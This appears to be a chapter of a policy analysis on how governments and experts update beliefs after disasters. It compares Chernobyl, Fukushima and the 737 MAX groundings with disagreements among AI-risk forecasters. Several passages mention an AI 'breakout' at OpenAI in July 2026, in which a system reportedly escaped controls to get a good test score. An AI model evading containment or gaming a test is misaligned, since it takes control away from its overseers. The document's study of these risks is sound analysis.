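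*Contested science* recorded individuals' beliefs before and after they saw evidence, instead of comparing groups. On nanotechnology, about 9 percent became more extreme in the direction they already favored, and nearly all of them had started with a strong belief in its benefits. On climate change, about 12 percent became more extreme, and they came from across the range of opinion. Others became more moderate, kept the same view, switched sides or formed an opinion for the first time. Some of these changes may be noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

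### From participants to governments

The most reliable finding, that people usually shift their views in the direction of clear evidence, describes averages over hundreds of people. A few people who react against the evidence barely change an average, but a government's AI policy may depend on one or two individuals. If leaders were like the participants in *Contested science*, the chance that at least one of two rival leaders would become more extreme after reading the evidence would be about 17 percent on nanotechnology and 22 percent on climate change.

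Leaders also have advisers, who know far more than students or online volunteers. Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts that this knowledge makes polarization more likely when experts have already divided over similar evidence, and Plous's highly involved participants fit that prediction. It is less clear whether strong opinions have the same effect. Plous found more polarization among people with strong convictions, as did Miller and colleagues, but Kuhn and Lao found no such pattern.

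The experiments also removed some of the obstacles that governments face. Participants had to look at the evidence they were given, whereas officials can ignore a report or ask only for analyses that support current policy. No participant had to decide whether to trust a rival's account of its own accident. Guess and Coppock suggest that evidence might push people's views further apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other, but leave the question to future research. They and Lord and colleagues studied Americans, so their results are weak evidence about how officials in Beijing would respond.

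A survey experiment on AI incidents could fill some of these gaps if it ran in both the United States and China. Researchers would first ask participants whether safeguards or the systems' own behavior mattered more, then randomly assign them to read about a contained breakout, a breakout that caused serious harm or an unrelated subject. Afterwards they would ask separately how many breakouts to expect next year, what caused this one, how likely a catastrophe is and whether governments should slow development. If the harmful breakout moved everyone the same way and the contained one divided people according to their earlier views on safeguards, that would support the explanation based on disputed evidence. Varying whether the report came from an American or a Chinese company would show how much people discount a warning because of its source.

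## How states responded to Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Dozens of governments had much the same evidence at the same time after the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986, the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. In each case, some people blamed the operators or the circumstances and others blamed the technology itself. The security and misalignment accounts of AI breakouts differ in a similar way.

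### What Soviet leaders knew about Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear station in Soviet Ukraine exploded while operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the plant's equipment. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

One explanation for the Chernobyl accident was operator error. The operators had let the power fall far below the planned level, withdrawn nearly all the control rods and switched off safety systems. The other explanation was the design of the reactor, a Soviet type called the RBMK. At low power, steam bubbles in its cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which then produced more steam. The control rods made this worse because each had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators lowered a fully raised rod to stop the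 reactor, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

The Soviet Politburo's secret record, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), shows that its members heard both explanations, staff error and flawed design, on 3 July. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, told them that staff mistakes were the main cause but that serious design flaws had contributed, including the behavior of the control rods. He proposed finishing the six RBMK units under construction and starting no more. A. G. Meshkov, a senior official in the ministry whose institute had designed the reactor, insisted that it was safe if staff followed the rules. His minister, Efim Slavsky, called the accident a "hand-made explosion". The chemist Valery Legasov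 said the reactor's weak spot had been common knowledge for 15 years.

According to another set of notes on the session, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Meshkov that these reactors were dangerous and should be banned. Everyone at the session had the same evidence, and the officials who blamed only the operators came from the ministry responsible for the reactor.

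### How the international explanation changed

At the end of August, Legasov presented the Soviet account in Vienna to more than 500 experts from 62 countries. The delegation described the steam problem but not the rods. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote up the meeting within a week. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) attributed the explosion to "a remarkable range of human errors" and broken rules, and said that features of the reactor had amplified their effects.

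The group revised its first account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after receiving reports from two Soviet committees. It now thought that the rods had probably turned a dangerous situation into a destructive one, and that its first report would have been different if the delegation had revealed the flaw. Some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, no rule had prohibited running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat. The first report had also blamed staff for disabling an automatic shutdown that normal procedures required them to disable at low power.

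The group shifted its emphasis toward the reactor's design, but it still faulted the operators for leaving too few rods in the core and for changing the test on the spot. It also cautioned that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge.

In 1986, experts from dozens of countries had therefore agreed on the cause of the Chernobyl accident based on a record that one government had selected. The advisers knew that other explanations were possible, but they found the Soviet one plausible and didn't develop alternatives. Their agreement was weak evidence that the explanation was complete.

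### Why Western regulators thought their reactors were different

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, published *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* in April 1989. Its staff concluded that American rules needed no immediate changes. In commercial American reactors, steam bubbles generally slow the reaction. The NRC in effect gave Chernobyl a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that these reactors were dangerous.

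The staff took their facts from an American study that relied on the Soviet report and the IAEA's 1986 summary, so the account they used left out the flaw in the control rods. This probably made little difference to their conclusion, because a flaw peculiar to Soviet rods would have given them one more reason to think Chernobyl was irrelevant to American reactors.

The operator-error account should have worried other countries more than the design account, because every reactor has operators. Yet Nuclear Engineering International reports that Western nuclear professionals used both accounts to reassure the public, stressing the differences in design while endorsing the Soviet emphasis on human error. The NRC did draw some lessons from the operators' mistakes, and recommended a fresh look at how plants approve unusual tests and at accidents that begin at low power.

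Governments agreed more easily on what to do after an accident than on how to prevent one. Soon after Chernobyl, IAEA members adopted two conventions on cooperation in nuclear emergencies, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Governments want prompt warning of fallout whatever caused the explosion, so they could agree without a complete explanation of the accident. In the early 1990s, however, international safety standards were still voluntary, and the United States and some other countries thought compulsory ones would infringe on national sovereignty.

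The Soviet Union planned to keep expanding nuclear power. A CIA report summarized in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) estimated that, because of the accident, the country would lose only four or five of the 35 reactors it planned to build between 1986 and 1990. Most of the planned reactors were a newer type, so the government could accept that the RBMK was dangerous without giving up its energy policy.

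### Chernobyl and Soviet views of nuclear war

Chernobyl may have affected Soviet thinking about nuclear weapons more than plans for nuclear power. Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the accident led Soviet leaders to treat disarmament as a moral duty for the first time, apart from any political calculation. Gorbachev tried out a new argument on former US president Richard Nixon, that a country losing an arms race could slowly kill its rival by exploding its bombs on its own soil.

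In the months after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces. At a summit in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. In a 2006 article quoted by The Cipher Brief, Gorbachev wrote that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else" and made it much easier to imagine the effects of a nuclear bomb.

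However, in the months before the explosion, Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. He also wanted to end the arms race to pay for domestic reform, and he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of it. Zubok adds that Soviet leaders had accepted since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. Chernobyl most plausibly strengthened a conviction that Gorbachev already held and gave him a vivid argument for it. Recollections from decades later can't show how much he would have done without the accident.

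Obstacles to a deal also remained after one leader changed his view of the danger. The Reykjavik summit collapsed because Reagan refused to give up plans to test missile defenses in space.

### Germany's exit after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Germany quickly shut seven of its 17 reactors and announced that it would close the rest by 2022. Five months earlier, the same government had decided to abandon a phase-out dating from 2001.

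According to *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015), Belgium and Switzerland also turned against nuclear power, and plans for new programs stalled in Italy and Venezuela. Most countries that already relied on nuclear power, including China, France, Britain and the United States, stayed committed to it.

Most people accepted that the tsunami had disabled the Fukushima plant, but they disagreed about what kind of accident this was. The psychologist Wouter Poortinga suggested in PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect* that the British saw it as the result of an earthquake and a tsunami, which were unlikely in Britain. He noted that one could also call it man-made, as an official report had done. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, told parliament in June 2011 that the accident had changed her mind about nuclear power because it had happened in a high-technology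 country like Japan.

Germany is no more exposed to tsunamis than Britain. A government learns much more about its own reactors from Fukushima if it treats the accident as a failure in a competent country rather than as a tsunami disaster. Germany also decided to phase out nuclear power a year before Japan's parliamentary inquiry described the accident as man-made, so it didn't wait for an agreed explanation.

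Germany's decision may also have been political. Public opinion had turned against nuclear power even among supporters of the governing parties, which risked losing votes if they kept the reactors running. It is impossible to say how much of the change came from Merkel revising her estimate of the danger and how much from her voters revising theirs.

### What surveys found before and after nuclear accidents

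Panel surveys, which question the same people before and after an event, give the best evidence of how the public reacted. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland three times: in autumn 2010, immediately after the Fukushima accident, and six months later. Acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately on average. Answers were highly correlated across the three rounds, so the people who had favored nuclear power most before the accident mostly still favored it most afterwards. Their earlier attitudes also strongly influenced how they judged scenarios for Switzerland's future energy supply.

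These results don't show whether supporters and opponents changed their views by the same amount. The correlation between rounds would be perfect if everyone's acceptance had fallen by one point, but also if every gap between people had doubled.

Jones and colleagues describe a study of a British community near a nuclear power station, where attitudes to nuclear power became slightly more negative after Chernobyl. The shift was strongly related to people's general views of the technology, and those more in favor of it were less likely to see Chernobyl as a catastrophe. Prior attitudes therefore seem to have influenced how much people's views changed. The overall negative shift fits the laboratory finding that clear bad news seldom makes a group more confident.

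An accident's effect on public opinion can also fade. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* followed a group of Dutch citizens whose attitudes were more negative one month after the explosion but had partly recovered five months later. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* found that concern about nuclear power in Japan was higher in 2013 than in 2010 but had fallen by 2016. A few years without an accident are only weak evidence of safety, so fading attention probably explains more of the decline than Bayesian updating does.

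Estimates of risk and views on policy can recover at different speeds. Huang found that acceptance of nuclear power dropped near China's Tianwan plant after Fukushima. A follow-up three years later, *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China*, found that most measures of perceived risk had recovered at least partly, but people were more opposed to having a plant in their own city than before the accident. Kubota reports that the link between perceived risk and opposition to nuclear power varies considerably between countries.

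Jones and colleagues studied how supporters of nuclear power in Britain kept their view after the accident. About a month after it, 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield designed an electricity supply for the country, choosing from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports. They used about as much nuclear power as a separate group had the year before. Supporters mostly defended their position by stressing that Britain needed nuclear power. The comparison is weak evidence about whether individuals changed their minds, because the two groups contained different people and the later group were all volunteers from one university.

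Earlier work after Chernobyl identified four ways supporters of nuclear power could reconcile an accident with their views. They could dismiss it as a rare event, say it was irrelevant to their own country, emphasize the benefits of nuclear power, or expect the accident to make the industry safer. The first two imply a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning the accident barely changes their estimate of the risk. The last could push the ratio below 1, meaning the accident lowers that estimate. Supporters who emphasize the benefits can become more worried about accidents and still think the electricity is worth the risk.

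Poortinga told PoliticsHome that his team of specialists had expected Britain's "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power to disappear after an accident like Fukushima, but support fell only moderately and temporarily.

Studies comparing countries give mixed explanations for why reactions differed. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, which covered more than 23,000 people in 41 countries, found that support for nuclear power fell more in places closer to Fukushima and in countries that were building reactors. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* found that a model based on countries' circumstances explained little of the shift in opinion, apart from the effect of their dependence on nuclear power.

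### Three days in March 2019

The first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, told airlines how pilots should handle a suspected fault, but let the model keep flying. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157. China grounded its 737 MAXs the next day, pointing out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after takeoff.

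The FAA let the aircraft keep flying for two more days, saying it had no data showing it was unsafe. According to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*, about 40 countries had acted by the time Canada joined them on 13 March, and Canada cited satellite data that showed possible but unproven similarities between the crashes. The United States followed hours later. In its emergency order, the FAA (2019) cited the satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage, which raised "the possibility of a shared cause".

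A regulator could have estimated the probability of a design flaw before those data arrived. Suppose a fleet of this size would average one fatal crash every 20 years if the design were sound and one a year if it were flawed. A second crash within five months of the first is then about 17 times as likely if the design is flawed. A regulator who put the probability of a flaw at 10 percent after the first crash would raise it to 65 percent after the second. If the satellite data and wreckage, taken together, were also five times as likely if the design was flawed, the probability would rise to 90 percent.

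China's regulator would have grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA, even if their beliefs were identical, if it acted at a 50 percent probability that the aircraft was unsafe and the FAA acted at 80 percent. The same order would result if both acted at 50 percent but the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, started at 3 percent. Its estimate would then have risen to 34 percent after the second crash and 72 percent with the new data. Neither regulator published a probability, so the dates alone can't show whether they disagreed about the danger or about how much danger to accept.

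Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension of 737 MAX flights while maintaining full confidence in the aircraft's safety, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Its response shows that whether to ground an aircraft and whether the aircraft is safe can be separate questions.

Investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software, which could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly when a single sensor gave a false reading. Regulators accepted that the software needed fixing but reached very different decisions about when the aircraft could fly again.

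| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Approved the repaired aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the United States cleared the plane to fly again. Regulators agreed on what had gone wrong, but that didn't settle whether the repair was good enough.

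### What the rules for crash investigations contribute

Under international civil aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, which is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative to take part. American investigators therefore had a right to join the Ethiopian inquiry. French specialists read the flight recorders.

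No such rule applied to Chernobyl. Foreign experts could question the Soviet delegation in Vienna, but they depended on it for the basic facts. They took six years to correct an omission that the Politburo could have corrected at once. It is harder for one country to leave out a design flaw when several countries handle the physical evidence.

Joint investigation did little to speed up the first groundings, though. China acted before anyone had analyzed the wreckage, and the flight recorders didn't reach France until 14 March, the day after the American grounding order. The rules on joint investigation contributed more to the shared explanation that followed, which gave regulators a specific piece of software to repair and test.

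Investigators with the same flight data still disagreed about parts of the explanation. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, American investigators accepted that the software had repeatedly forced the nose down, but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's response. They also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault. An unusually thorough joint inquiry had not settled the old disagreement over human error and design, although by then the disagreement no longer affected whether the aircraft was flying.

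### Did agreement on the cause come first?

In the three cases, governments sometimes acted together without agreeing on the cause and sometimes agreed on much of the cause without acting together.

| Decision | Agreement on the cause at the time | Agreement on action |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency conventions after Chernobyl | Broad, but based on an incomplete account | Yes |
| Nuclear policy after Fukushima | On the tsunami's role, but not on what it implied for other countries | No |
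| Grounding the 737 MAX | Only a suspicion that the crashes were linked | Yes, within three days |
| Returning the 737 MAX to service | On the software fault | Eventually, over more than two years |

What governments were asked to give up seems to have mattered more. Only 387 of the Boeing aircraft were in service worldwide, 74 of them registered in the United States, according to Louisville Public Media (2019). A regulator could ground them on a suspicion and reverse the decision later. Closing a country's reactors is much harder to undo, and a government that depends on them has more reason to demand proof that they are dangerous.

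A few cases can't establish this as a rule, and states' interests explain most of their choices about as well as their beliefs do. American officials had a major manufacturer to protect. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing its own competitor to the 737, which could help explain why it was the first to ground the aircraft and among the last to fly it again. But Chinese airlines operated more of the aircraft than American ones did, so the early grounding was costly for them.

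Famous disasters are also a misleading sample of accidents, because everyone hears about them. Chernobyl had a precursor at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, and engineers at the Ignalina plant discovered the flaw in the control rods in 1983. This evidence might have prevented the disaster, and all three plants were in the Soviet Union. But the IAEA's advisers found that the operators at Chernobyl hadn't known the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident, and that nobody had followed up the warning from Ignalina.

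## What expert panels show about disagreement over AI risk

Most people in the persuasion experiments weren't specialists and spent only a short time with the evidence, whereas governments have expert advisers and years to argue. A series of forecasting panels comes closest to testing those conditions. In these panels, informed people who disagree about AI risk share their reasons over weeks or months and state their probabilities.

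### The 2022 tournament

In the summer of 2022, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier contests to predict world events. Participants made forecasts alone and then argued in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

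| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

In the table, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists. The disagreement was substantial, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the results. Few people changed their minds during four months of argument.

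### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and half were skeptical. The concerned participants were all specialists in the field, and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters.

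The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. In log-odds, the gap shrank from 5.8 to 5.3. If everyone treated each AI incident as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of catastrophe, it would take about five incidents to raise the skeptics' median to 20 percent. The same incidents would raise the concerned group's median to 98 percent.

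Given Aumann's theorem and its extensions, these two groups probably had different priors, unless they reasoned badly or distrusted one another. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents the study as a test of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The groups were much closer on the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlighted that some skeptics expect a catastrophe eventually. The groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200 for the period up to 2100, but only 1.6 for the next thousand years. This comparison is rough because the longer question covers more kinds of harm. Still, much of the dispute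 seems to be about how soon AI becomes dangerous and how long people will have to prepare.

### The search for a decisive event

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the longer-term risk. For each crux, they made two *conditional forecasts*, the probability of catastrophe if the event in question happened and the probability if it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's code and data, lists these forecasts by camp.

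One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

A little algebra shows why even a dramatic event may be expected to do so little. Suppose the skeptics give an event a probability of *a*, and the concerned group gives it *b*. The skeptics' probability of catastrophe will be *s*₁ if the event happens and *s*₀ if it doesn't. Their present probability has to be the average of those two, weighted by *a*. The concerned group weights them by *b*, so it expects the skeptics' probability to rise by

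$$(b-a)(s_1-s_0)$$

For example, suppose the skeptics give an event a 10 percent chance of happening and the concerned group gives it 40 percent. If the event would raise the skeptics' estimate of the risk from 0.12 to 1 percent, it is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 8. Yet the concerned group should expect the skeptics' estimate to rise by only 0.3 percentage points on average. If both groups thought the event equally likely, the expected rise would be zero. A good crux therefore has to be something that the two sides predict differently and that would change their minds.

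### What has happened since

The crux about self-copying systems remains open until 2030. The July 2026 breakout at OpenAI meets at most part of the description, because escaping to get a good test score isn't the same as gathering resources or resisting shutdown. The Institute doesn't appear to have published new probabilities from the same 22 people, so it isn't known whether the breakout changed their estimates.

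Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores AI systems reached on three standard tests, and superforecasters had assigned lower ones.

Repeated surveys of a larger panel show that forecasts have changed somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

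| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months of news, the gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the public fell further behind the experts. This fits the idea that the skeptics of 2023 disagreed largely about the speed of AI progress, since evidence of fast progress should move such people most. It isn't proof, because the panel had different members and the question was about AI's importance, not its danger. The averages also hide a lot of individual movement. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than that amount.

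Despite agreement on how much AI will matter, the survey found disagreement on whether its effects will be good. About 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public. The survey closed two months before the July breakout, so it can't show how the panel reacted to the breakout.

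The panel also agreed about the near future but disagreed about later years. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. Superforecasters, experts and the public all gave median forecasts of between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. But superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public not until 2037, a nine-year gap that was not apparent from the 2026 forecasts.

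### Who forecast AI progress best

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
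| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd himself made one of the misses in the table, and had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says he made his early errors partly because he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

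This record is a reason for governments to give company leaders' forecasts of capabilities more weight than many people do. It is much weaker evidence about whom to believe on H, because an engineer may be very good at predicting what next year's model will do without having any special insight into whether a race ends in catastrophe.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, went from too fast to too slow in less than a year. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over all programming and then reaching superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 percent. At that point, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early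 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone forward to mid-2028. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4 percent.

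They then looked for what was wrong with the model. An observer with a misspecified model needs to take this step, and Bayes' rule doesn't include it. Several of their other methods, such as projecting forward the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, gave similar dates.

The same data had supported very different forecasts before. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that people disagree strongly about whether METR's task lengths should grow faster than exponentially, and that this can produce "vastly different predictions". Two governments have the same problem when they are unsure what an accident record measures.

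In the spring, the forecasting panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century. The 23-year gap between that forecast and 2027 is partly due to differing definitions and partly due to the panel having answered before METR's estimate appeared, but these two factors probably don't explain all of it.

### Agreement about the present

Anthropic's staff see AI development more closely than most people do. In August 2026, the company asked 1,334 of them and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but differed about what would come next.

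In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the adults surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff and the public therefore seem to agree on how AI affects jobs but start from different estimates of how much work it will do. This disagreement is easier to resolve than one about failure models, because the estimates can be checked as 2030 approaches. The staff aren't neutral, since they have a financial stake in AI's success, and people who expect rapid progress may be more inclined to join them. But they also have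 more experience of what AI does for their work. Among those who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of the public.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Two assessors can also reach the same conclusion about danger but disagree about what supports it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. It argues, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

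Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

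Made-up numbers show what is at stake in the difference. Suppose two assessors each estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities.

| | System has dangerous goals | It is capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if capability becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Assessor B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

A and B give the same estimate today. Once the systems become capable enough, B's estimate is 50 times A's, although neither has changed their mind about goals or safeguards. A joint statement from two governments that present systems are safe could hide the same disagreement, which would become apparent just as the systems became dangerous.

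In November, METR again agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a threshold is useful only if people agree on when it has been crossed, and Anthropic and METR did not agree even though METR had extensive access to the company's private data.

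### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Both were published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new methods and people keep control during that process. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI. They don't claim that AI is useless, the view that Understanding AI places at the opposite extreme from *AI 2027*.

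In November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published a list of points on which authors from both camps agreed. They expected AI to outgrow most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI must not control critical systems and that companies should be more open about what they build.

The list is useful partly because it identifies news that can't settle the argument. If both camps expected high test scores, then high scores do little to favor either side, however impressive they are. The lack of large economic effects so far is also weak evidence, since Todd, who takes fast progress seriously, predicted it too.

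Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in the joint list that "strong" artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. This clearly commits them to changing their minds if that happens, but a government waiting for the same evidence would get it very late. The AI Futures Project compares its forecasts with published measures of progress and has moved its dates both earlier and later as results came in.

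Those revisions are about speed, but in the November update Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align such systems, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is working isn't direct evidence about whether companies are on track with alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the estimate and still expect slow adoption and continued human control, because faster research inside one company doesn't necessarily mean faster change outside it.

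The Institute's panel is divided in much the same way. In spring 2026, its experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI in 2040 would rank with electricity and a 35 percent chance that it would rank higher.

### Chinese and American researchers

None of these panels was designed to compare Chinese and American specialists, and there is little direct evidence about how their views differ. The clearest comparison dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences how long it would be until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 28 years among those who had studied in China as undergraduates and 76 years among those who had studied in the United States.

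The Chinese and American experts were publishing at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so unequal access to research is a poor explanation for the 48-year gap. But the question was about timing rather than danger, and the answers predate ChatGPT by six years, so they can't show what either country's experts think now. A Chinese–American adversarial collaboration would be a better guide, and one with 22 participants needn't be expensive.

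### Agreeing in advance what an incident would mean

Conditional forecasts could also help governments. After an accident, each side can choose the interpretation that suits it. A written forecast records what each side thought an accident would mean before it knew whose system would fail.

Two states could both give H a probability of 0.5 and put the chance of a serious breakout in the next year at 30 percent.

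| | H if there is a breakout | H if there isn't | Implied likelihood ratio of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1/2 |
| State 2 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 3 |

The two give identical present probabilities, so only their conditional forecasts show that they have different failure models. These forecasts can also be used to check State 1 against the martingale rule, which requires that if a breakout would make it less worried, a year without one must make it more worried.

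METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what various hypothetical test results would imply about the future pace of AI progress. In a larger study the Institute reported in 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated that AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical threshold only after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Because they had said beforehand what crossing the threshold would mean, it was harder to play down its importance afterwards.

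Real incidents rarely match the question this closely. A forecast about "a serious breakout" might not specify whether the developer had switched off some guardrails, as OpenAI had in July. A government could reasonably argue that this detail changed the likelihood ratio, or it could use it as an excuse. More precise questions leave less room for excuses but are less likely to fit what happens.

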